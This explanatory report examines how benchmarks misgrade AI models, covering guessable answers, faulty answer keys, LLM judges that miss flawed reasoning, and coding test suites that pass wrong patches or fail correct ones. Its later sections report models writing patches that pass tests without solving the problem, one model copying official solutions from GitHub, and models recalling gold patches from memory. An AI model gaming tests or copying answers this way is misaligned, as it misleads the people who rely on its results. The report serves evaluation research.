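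Newer models make fewer such errors, though the measured share depends heavily on what counts as an error. Wang and colleagues found only 2 flawed solutions among 69 accepted ones from a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but they read only its final write-ups, many of which left out too much detail to check. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard academic questions. Of 154 correct answers, 24 (15.6%) came with at least one false step. They counted any false claim, even if the answer did not depend on it, so these answers may still have had a valid argument. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It defines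 "flawed" as scoring below 0.8 on a measure of reasoning quality, and a different cut-off would give a different share.

### Lucky guesses

Another of Wang and colleagues' problems is to find the last digit of a tower of powers, 24 raised to the power of 24 and so on, 24 levels high. Powers of 24 end only in 4 or 6, so a model that works this out and then guesses between the two is right half the time.

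If k answers are equally plausible, a single guess misses with probability 1 − 1/k. The chance that at least one of N independent guesses is right is therefore

P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − 1/k)^N

| Plausible answers (k) | 1 guess | 10 guesses | 100 guesses | 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 25% | 94.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
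| 100 | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses at random can thus reach 94% coverage with ten samples. Real models guess some options more often than others, so their coverage grows more slowly. A model that always picks the same option for a given question gets about a quarter of the questions right, however many samples it draws. For guesses that are right 1/k of the time on average, the formula gives the highest coverage that guessing alone can produce.

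Guessing also inflates scores from a single attempt. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) calculates the effect for a model that answers a share K of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses uniformly among k options on the rest. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)/k, and the lucky share of its correct answers is (1 − K)/(k·a). A model with 70% accuracy on four-option questions answers 60% of them without guessing, and one in seven of its correct answers is luck. At 40% accuracy, half of its correct answers are luck. With ten options and 70% accuracy, the lucky share falls to about 5%. The model's confidence cannot separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one, because the model had equally little information in both cases.

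Benchmark designers reduce this problem by choosing answers that are hard to guess. Epoch AI, a research institute, designed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. That protects a single attempt well, but not necessarily a hundred, as the table shows. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and turns the symbolic answers into numbers. The answer to one problem was originally a formula for the rate at which particles called axions convert to photons in a material. The final version gives values for the coupling strength, the refractive index and other quantities, and the answer is the rate in two cases. This makes guessing impractical and avoids most disputes about notation.

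A model can recall an answer even when there are many possible answers. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was given an AIME problem with 1,000 possible answers. It described seven steps and gave the correct answer, 245, without carrying out any of the calculations. The answer may well have been in its training data.

### Wrong and incomplete answer keys

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question from CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics. The question asks for the lowest energy of a small quantum magnet whose coupling constants all equal 1, but it omits the formula for the energy. Physicists write that formula with either of two sets of operators, one half the size of the other. Each term multiplies two operators, so the two energies differ by a factor of four. If the answer key lists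 only one value, the matcher rejects the other, although the question allows both. The auditors repaired the question by adding the formula.

The answer key can also be wrong for the question as written. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports in its January 2026 changelog that a public sample problem was worded incorrectly. Several models had correctly solved the problem as written but received no credit.

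Such errors are more common than benchmark creators have tended to assume. Earlier research cited by Stanford AI Lab found flaws in up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, the grade-school set that includes the cookie problem. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from HLE and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or unphysical.

FrontierMath shows that a spot check can badly underestimate a benchmark's error rate. Second reviews of a random sample of its problems had found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem before publication but missed many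 errors.

In a similar but smaller case, Chandra and colleagues first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. They then went back to the physicists who had contributed the problems and found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. Each time, the model's answer matched the corrected one, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Rechecking only the answers that differ from the key can miss an error that the key and the model share. Shared errors are possible here because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, and an answer that is hard to guess does not rule them out.

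In the broadest of these audits, by Ansari and colleagues, physicists examined 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 (63%) to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 (31%) to graders that rejected correct answers, often over notation, and 19 (6%) to the model. The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's scores on the three benchmarks that experts wrote from scratch.

| Benchmark | Score before | Score after | Questions before | Questions after |
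|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, physics questions | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202 | 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50 | 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70 | 54 |

The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed-matter problems, is the most convincing. The auditors repaired 29 questions, dropped one and kept the same grader. On HLE, they dropped 86 questions, all of which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run. Removing 86 questions that scored zero from a set of 202 would by itself raise a score of 47.3% to about 82%. Nobody looked for faulty questions among those the model had apparently answered correctly, so the corrected score may be too high. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often answered the excluded questions correctly. On CritPt, they had no access to the official answers and derived their own. The model scored 82.6% with these answers even before they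 reworded any questions, so most of the rise came from the change in grading.

### Why wrong keys matter more near the top

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, the affected questions are as hard as the rest, and no response matches a wrong key. A model with true accuracy a then scores 0.95a, because the matcher rejects 5% of its correct answers as well as all its wrong ones.

| True accuracy | Reported score | Share of rejected responses that are correct |
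|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31.0% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 71.0% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

When the weakest model's answer is rejected, the model has nearly always made a real error, but when the model with 98% accuracy is rejected, the reference answer is usually wrong. Correct answers alone can't produce a score above 95%, so a model that scores higher must have reproduced some of the wrong reference answers, perhaps because the test leaked into its training data.

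Rankings are also fragile near the top, where the real differences are small. According to Stanford AI Lab, DeepSeek-R1 scored third-lowest in a comparison on GSM8K but rose to second place after the questions were revised. On FrontierMath, by contrast, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that corrections raised all models' scores but left the rankings similar. Scores on the old version were far apart, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 10% and Gemini 3 Pro at 38% on the main set, so even many faulty problems would not necessarily have changed the models' order.

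High scores do make an audit easier, because there are fewer rejected responses to read and more of them point to faulty keys.

### How well models spot flawed reasoning

A language model could in principle read the working and catch errors that a matcher misses. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this with a dataset called VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". They took correctly solved mathematics problems, mostly from GSM8K and MATH, and damaged the reasoning without changing the final answer. They deleted a premise from the problem, removed an essential step, shuffled the steps, or had a model write a circular argument. Six frontier models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless work, so a 3 for a damaged solution counted as a failure. They also gave a selection of the tasks to 195 people.

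| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or higher | 80.8% |
| Grade a sound solution | about 92% | 83.1% |
| Grade a flawed solution with a wrong answer | about 96% | 80.3% |
| Grade a flawed solution with the right answer | 47.9% (GPT-5.4) to 78.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 74.5% |

The comparison somewhat favours people, who graded only problems derived from GSM8K, while the models also graded harder ones. The models' own results still differ sharply between the last two rows. In their written reasoning, the models often solved the problem themselves, found that the answers agreed, and then overlooked or excused the flaws, which may explain the difference. When Sun and colleagues replaced the internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one in three smaller open models, verdicts flipped, so the answer itself was influencing how the models judged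 the steps.

Some of the failures depend on a strict definition of a flaw. One problem asks how many hours of a 52-hour show remain for Friday. The damaged solution includes every correct calculation but gives the Monday-to-Thursday total before the daily figures it adds up. GPT-5.4 identified the scrambled order but still gave full marks. That broke the grading instructions, but many teachers would have done the same. The models did much better on circular arguments, which give no support to the answer. People were close to chance on missing steps.

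This weakness matters most for a judge that works after a matcher, because every solution it reads has the right answer. Telling the judge the reference answer doesn't appear to help. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors with and without a certified answer. Among flawed solutions with a wrong final answer, providing the certified answer raised the share the models caught by 30 percentage points. Among flawed solutions with the right final answer, the change was −8 points, with a 95% interval from −20 to +3. Testing such a judge on a mixture of right and wrong answers will therefore make it look more useful than it is.

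### Whether the reasoning should count

The arguments for grading only the answer are that it is more reliable and costs less than grading the reasoning too. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, physicists and a panel of language models agreed on whether the final answer was correct for 95.6% of the solutions, but they agreed on whether the reasoning contained an error for only 79.3%. Chandra and colleagues decided against using a model judge, even to compare formulas, because it would add its own errors. Answer matching also gives full credit to a valid method that nobody anticipated. If the answer is a long number, a flawed method will rarely produce it by accident.

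The argument for grading the reasoning is that people usually want a score to show whether a model can solve problems that have no answer key, and a shortcut that succeeds on a benchmark may fail there. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) estimates that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the correct answers from frontier models came from guessing, numerical search or similar shortcuts. The share rose from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on HLE. Excluding shortcuts can also change how models rank. GPT-5.5 led Kimi K3 by 48.1% to 46.9% on answers alone but trailed it by 38.0% to 41.7% once shortcuts no longer counted.

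These estimates come from a model judge that agreed with human experts on only about 75% of solutions. It found 61% of the shortcuts the experts identified, and its overall figures imply that the experts considered about a third of the solutions it flagged legitimate. Ren and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because the judge flagged fewer solutions than the experts did. But more than a third of the solutions in that sample were shortcuts. Where shortcuts are rarer, false alarms could outnumber misses, which would make the estimates too high.

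One of their examples shows that the definition is contestable too. The problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves that the answer is right, even though the solution is poor evidence of skill in number theory.

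Answer matching suits problems whose answers are hard to guess. It is especially suitable when the user needs only the answer, or when an evaluator is comparing many models whose scores differ by less than a judge's likely error. The reasoning must be graded too when someone will rely on it, as with proofs, scientific derivations, worked solutions for students and solutions that developers keep as training examples. For a benchmark that claims to measure reasoning, the evaluator can match every answer, have experts read a random sample of the accepted solutions, and publish both results. If 16 of 100 sampled solutions were flawed, the share of flawed solutions among all those accepted would probably be within about 7 percentage points of 16%.

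## Test suites: wrong programs that pass and correct programs that fail

Most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try, so a test suite only samples a program's behaviour. If a program passes, none of the tested inputs exposed a fault, but other inputs still might. Correct programs can also fail, which happens when a test requires behaviour that the task doesn't specify. Both errors are common in the benchmarks used to compare coding models, and changing the tests to reduce one can increase the other.

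### A bug that three tests miss

One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* shows a wrong solution by ChatGPT, which works like this simplified version:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first line of the function already computes the right answer. The second line converts that answer to a set and back to a list, which can change its order because Python sets do not preserve order. The table shows three of HumanEval's original inputs, followed by one the study added.

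| Input lists | Correct result | Function returns |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The original inputs miss the bug because of how the standard version of Python stores small sets. It places whole numbers by their remainder after division by eight, so the numbers from 0 to 7 come out in ascending order. The number 8 has remainder 0, so it comes out ahead of 1 and 6. Each of the three original inputs contains an 8, but in only one of the two lists, so 8 is never in the result.

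How likely a suite is to miss a bug depends on how many inputs trigger it. If a program gives a wrong result on a share q of all inputs, and the suite consists of n inputs drawn independently at random, then

P(wrong program passes) = (1 − q)^n

| Share of inputs that trigger the bug | 10 tests | 764 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.9% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 90.4% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 46.6% |
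| 0.01% | 99.9% | 92.6% |

These are roughly the average numbers of tests per HumanEval problem before and after the study extended the benchmark. Even the larger suite would usually miss a bug that affects one input in 10,000. Real suites are not random samples, because test writers deliberately include cases such as empty lists and negative numbers. This helps only with the bugs they anticipate, and covering every input takes a formal proof.

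### Eighty times more tests

The researchers built their extended suite, HumanEval+, with a tool called EvalPlus. For each problem, ChatGPT read the reference solution and wrote about 30 inputs meant to be difficult. A program then made small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it had about 1,000 more. Running the reference solution on each input gave the expected output. To filter out invalid inputs, such as a negative number where only positive ones are allowed, the researchers wrote explicit input conditions for 83 of the 164 problems.

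The number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764 on average. The scores of four models from 2023 changed as follows:

| Model | Original tests | Extended tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

The two open models scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests, but both scored higher than it on the extended ones, so the weak tests had affected the ranking as well as the scores.

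Most of the additional tests were redundant. A reduced suite with about 16 tests per problem gave GPT-4 a score of 78.0%, close to the result with all 764. The most effective way to choose the tests was to keep the inputs on which other models' programs had failed.

The researchers also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs and three were too slow. One of them checks whether a date is valid and includes this condition:

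```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the function rejects any day above 30 in any month, including 31 December. The original tests did not expose the mistake. Correct programs would have failed any new tests that used this function's outputs as the expected answers, so the researchers first rewrote and tested all the reference solutions.

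### Tests taken from real projects

Each HumanEval problem requires a single function. In SWE-bench and its successors, a model receives the code of a real open-source project and a description of a problem, usually a bug report, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). The tests, which the model does not see, come from the gold patch, the change that solved the problem in the original project. Some tests fail before the gold patch is applied and pass afterward. The others pass both before and after, and check that a patch has not broken anything else.

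SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 from a pool of 1,699, after three developers had reviewed each one. SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks that require larger code changes and come with more detailed instructions.

The developers who wrote these tests wanted to confirm that one particular change worked. They had no reason to test for mistakes it didn't make, or to allow for other ways of solving the problem. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, describe the resulting faults with three sets of behaviour: T, which the tests check; P, which the prompt requires; and G, which the gold patch exhibits. In a well-formed task,

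T ⊆ P ⊆ G

The tests should check only what the prompt requires, and the gold patch should do everything the prompt requires. If the tests miss some required behaviour, the suite is incomplete and a wrong patch can pass. If they check behaviour the prompt doesn't require, the suite is overspecified and a correct patch can fail. A single suite can have both faults. The gold patch also has incidental behaviour that the prompt doesn't require, such as the exact wording of an error message, and other correct patches need not share it.

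### How many accepted patches are wrong

In an early study of three coding systems on SWE-bench Verified, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, 2025) found that 7.8% of patches were counted as correct even though they failed the project's existing full test suite.

Yao and colleagues used a language model to write new tests for each accepted patch. The model lists the prompt's requirements, looks for any that the patch may violate, and writes a test for each suspected violation. They keep a test only if the gold patch passes it, which guards against tests that expect the wrong behaviour. A second model then judges, without relying on the gold patch, whether the prompt requires the tested behaviour. A patch counts as refuted if it fails a test that meets both conditions.

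In one task, the model had to let users of a small programming language assign values to every second or third element of a list. Its patch passed the official tests, which always copied values from a separate list. It failed when a program used the feature to reverse a list in place, because it overwrote elements that it still needed to read.

Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 accepted runs by frontier models on five benchmarks and refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%). The last column of the table shows the false positive rate calculated from their counts, assuming that every rejected run was wrong and every refutation was right.

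| Benchmark | Runs | Accepted | Refuted | Share of accepted runs refuted | Share of wrong runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 23.8% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 23.5% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 26.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 22.7% |

The refuted share, which is one minus precision, varies sevenfold between benchmarks, while the false positive rate is nearly constant. DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon have the highest refuted shares, although their authors wrote the tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. Yao and colleagues correctly conclude that careful test design does not remove the problem, but the figures don't show that these tests are weaker than the others. Models failed more of these tasks, so there were more wrong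 patches for the tests to accept by mistake. The assumption behind the last column also makes the false positive rates of SWE-bench Verified and Pro look lower than they are, because their tests reject some correct patches and so fewer of the patches were wrong than the assumption implies.

The DeepSWE figure is disputed. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 1,344 accepted patches from five leading models on a later version of the benchmark and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The two audits used different models and runs, but most of the gap seems to come from how they judged the patches. Rajan found that 542 of the patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on some requirement stated in the instructions, which is close to the share that Yao and colleagues refuted. Two language models agreed that 47 of these were wrong. A stricter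 model review then confirmed 12 as wrong, classed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound.

Yao and colleagues also had to decide how to treat unclear instructions. If a prompt only implies a requirement and most models ignore it, they blame the prompt and do not refute the patch. They found such prompts in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. The share of accepted DeepSWE patches that are wrong could be anywhere from about 1% to 44%, depending on how strictly one reads the instructions.

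### What a suite would let through

The patches that models submit show only some of the weaknesses in a suite. A model under pressure to pass, for example in training, may find others. Rajan therefore took a sample of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and had a language model try to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the gold patch on further inputs and compared their behaviour. The table gives the share of tasks for which the model found a passing patch that behaved differently from the gold patch.

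| Attacking model | Different on any input | Different on an input the issue mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row used the same tests, so the result depends on the attacker as well as the suite. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. The attacker in the first two rows saw part of the gold patch, which a model in training would not, so the last row is closer to what a model could find by itself. The right-hand column is the safer measure of wrong patches, because a patch that differs from the gold patch only on inputs not mentioned in the issue may be a valid alternative. The 49 tasks come from only 2 of the benchmark's 12 projects.

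Comparing each patch with the gold patch changed the results considerably. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the gold patch, 31% of its passing patches were the correct fix, although it had been told not to solve the problem. If a fix is only a line or two, writing it may be the easiest way to pass. Rajan's original estimate for Sonnet 4 was 28.6% because it included three tasks on which only the real fix had passed.

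Tests also decide which examples go into training data. Rajan checked 873 agent runs used to train an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers had kept these runs because their patches passed the tests. All 873 patches differed in wording from the gold patch, and 19.4% also behaved differently from it on a case the issue describes. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong fixes, and a second reviewer's verdicts put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%. The same method, which used no human labels, gave 5.4% for a second training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% for a third, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

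In 15 of the cases the first reviewer considered harmless, the model's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did. The gold patch is therefore useful evidence of correct behaviour but doesn't define it.

### Tests that require unstated details

One SWE-bench Verified task is to fix an issue in Django, a web framework, where a date form crashes if someone submits a very large year. The hidden test requires the repaired form to return exactly the text "0-0-0", which isn't mentioned in the issue. A developer could reasonably make the form return the submitted values instead, as it already does for other invalid dates. That fix would stop the crash but fail the test. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives this as an example of an overspecified task.

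OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports how common such faults are among the hardest tasks. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description of 59.4% of the tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
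|---|---|
| Tests enforce specific implementation details ("narrow" tests) | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions the description does not mention ("wide" tests) | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, illustrates the narrow kind. The issue is a request to include type information in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developer created but the issue does not mention. A patch that produces the right diagrams but gives its function another name fails before any test runs. A task from sympy, the algebra library, illustrates the wide kind. The original change fixed three issues and its tests cover all three, but the model is given the description of only one.

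The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, and tasks with unfair tests are likely to be among them. Even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. The three developers who originally reviewed each task evidently missed many faults, possibly because it is hard to think of alternative solutions after reading the official one.

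GPT-5.2 still solved 31 of these tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some tasks or their gold patches from memory. An overspecified test thus favours a model that has seen the original solution in training over one that solves the problem independently. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

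Aggarwal and Hu looked for overspecified tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, had them judge whether every reasonable correct solution would pass, and flagged the task only if both answered no. On tasks that people had already assessed, this procedure flagged 89% of the overspecified ones and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of all tasks in Verified and 35% in Pro. The 30 best submissions to Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. Part of this gap may exist because flagged tasks are harder, but it remained above 50 percentage points when Aggarwal and Hu compared tasks of similar difficulty.

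### An 80% pass rate on a benchmark with 30% broken tasks

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, less than five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which explains the decision, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected each project, ran tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken (34.1%).

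The faults fall into four categories, which do not all affect scores in the same direction:

| Fault | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests, which enforce details the prompt does not specify | Correct patches fail |
| Underspecified prompts, which omit requirements that the tests check | Correct patches fail |
| Misleading prompts, which contradict the tests | Correct patches fail |
| Low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete patches pass |

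One task with a misleading prompt asks for code that converts entries in a table of contents to text. The prompt specifies the format down to individual characters, and its example begins with one space before a vertical bar. But the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the prompt exactly fails.

The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken and no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 70%. With that share broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. If it solved 90% of the sound tasks, it must have passed about 58% of the broken ones.

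This is possible because a task counts as broken when its verdict is unreliable, and a model can still pass many such tasks. A strict test accepts only one of several valid solutions, but a model may happen to choose that one or infer it from the surrounding code. Low-coverage tests, which make a task easier, were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agents' review and in 9.4% according to the engineers.

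A model can also remember the original solution or look it up. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier model with internet access that copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of those tasks.

Some of the accepted patches are incomplete or copied, and some of the rejected ones are correct, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 80.3%. A simple adjustment for the 30% therefore can't correct the score.

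### Tightening, loosening and rewriting

Adding tests to an incomplete suite can catch more wrong programs, but it can also make the suite reject correct ones. Suppose models submit 100 patches, 60 of them correct, and the tests accept all 60 along with 12 wrong ones, for a score of 72%. Someone adds tests that catch 9 of the 12 wrong patches, but some of the new tests also require a detail that the task description does not mention, and 15 correct patches fail them. The suite now accepts 45 correct patches and 3 wrong ones, for a score of 48%. The false positive rate has fallen from 30% to 7.5%, but the score has gone from 12 points too high to 12 points too low. A lower score after someone adds tests is therefore not enough to show that the old score was inflated.

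New tests are often plainly wrong as well. Rajan had a language model write tests to catch the wrong patches from the SWE-bench Verified experiment, then ran those tests on the gold patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed, so adding any of those 65 to the benchmark would have made it reject the original fix. One imported a function from the wrong place, and another asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour.

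Using a second language model to judge whether each new test caught its target did not solve the problem. The model approved 61 tests that Rajan could check by running them, and only 31 worked. In the clearest comparison, it reported that 7 of 8 weak tasks had been repaired, but only one of those seven had been. Running each test on both the correct and the wrong patch is more reliable than asking a model. Rajan later used this check on 324 wrong fixes in the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, and for 290 of them obtained a test that the correct version passes and the wrong one fails.

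A test that passes on the gold patch can still be too strict, because it may check one of the patch's incidental details. Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS, an existing tool that derives extra tests from the gold patch, and their own audit of each run agreed with only about half of the tool's rejections. They point out that such tests can penalise choices the prompt leaves open. Deriving tests from the prompt did not fully solve the problem either. A version of their own method that saves work by reusing one patch's tests on all other patches for the same task had the same level of agreement with the audit. Before adding a test, a benchmark developer should therefore run it on several correct solutions that different people or models wrote independently.

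Loosening a strict test risks letting wrong programs pass. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model relax the overspecified requirements in the tasks they had flagged on SWE-bench Verified. They kept a relaxed suite only if the unrepaired code still failed it and the gold patch and all previously passing patches passed it. They then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the reported problem, and 61% passed. Counting all the patches that passed as correct would add between 33 and 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 best submissions, or 7 to 12 percentage points.

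Some of those patches are probably wrong, because loosening any test suite lets more patches pass. To estimate this effect, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had failed on these tasks, 29% then passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and the researchers read a sample from each. In four of the five, the patches fixed the case in the issue but missed a related case that the removed requirement had covered. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat the gain of 33 to 60 tasks as an upper bound.

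A third option is to leave the tests alone and add the missing requirement to the instructions. Dan and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Pro. In one task, a program lists the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions said to use the folder name if an application's own name was unreadable, and two of the systems they tried reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The revised instructions require the program to remove the ".app" ending, and all five systems tested then passed. After each such edit, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new text. They kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

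This approach makes the task easier, because the instructions now specify something the model previously had to choose, but it does not make the tests accept more wrong patches. It fails where a test depends on how the gold patch is written, because stating the requirement would give away the solution. Dan and colleagues removed such tasks.

Altogether, they repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, which is 66% of the original benchmark. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review.

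| Fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions do not state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading program or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |

The 66% is much higher than OpenAI's 30%, mainly because it includes 228 repaired tasks with a faulty grading program or environment. For 223 of these, the only individual change was to the grading files, such as a script that ran an entire project's tests when only a few were relevant. Without the last two rows, 212 tasks remain, or 29% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's estimate.

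On the 642 tasks in the new version, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 99.4%. Flaws in the benchmark had caused many of the earlier failures. Dan and colleagues examined 27 repaired instructions, 18 of which belonged to tasks that every system had failed before. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those tasks.

A score so close to 100% shows that the tests now reject few correct patches, but a suite that accepted every patch would also produce a high score. The repairs did much less to stop wrong patches from passing. The engineers added one assertion but no new tests, and removed the tasks whose tests they found inadequate. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version, and for 23 of them found a patch that passes the official tests but fails an additional test that the gold patch passes. The repaired benchmark would therefore be risky as a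 source of training rewards without further tests. The result doesn't mean that 23% of Opus 5's solutions are wrong, because models trying to solve a task rarely submit such patches.

### Passing the tests and being ready to merge

Maintainers may refuse to merge a patch into the main code even if it does everything the issue asks, because they also consider whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and fits the existing design. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how far this standard differs from passing the tests. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

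Maintainers often disagree about code, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted 68%. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

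Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, errors that better tests could catch. Others worked but were poorly written. The tests correctly passed these based on their behaviour, but the score does not measure the share of issues a model can resolve without further human work. METR does not see the result as a fundamental limit on the models' abilities, because the models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Newer models may also do better.

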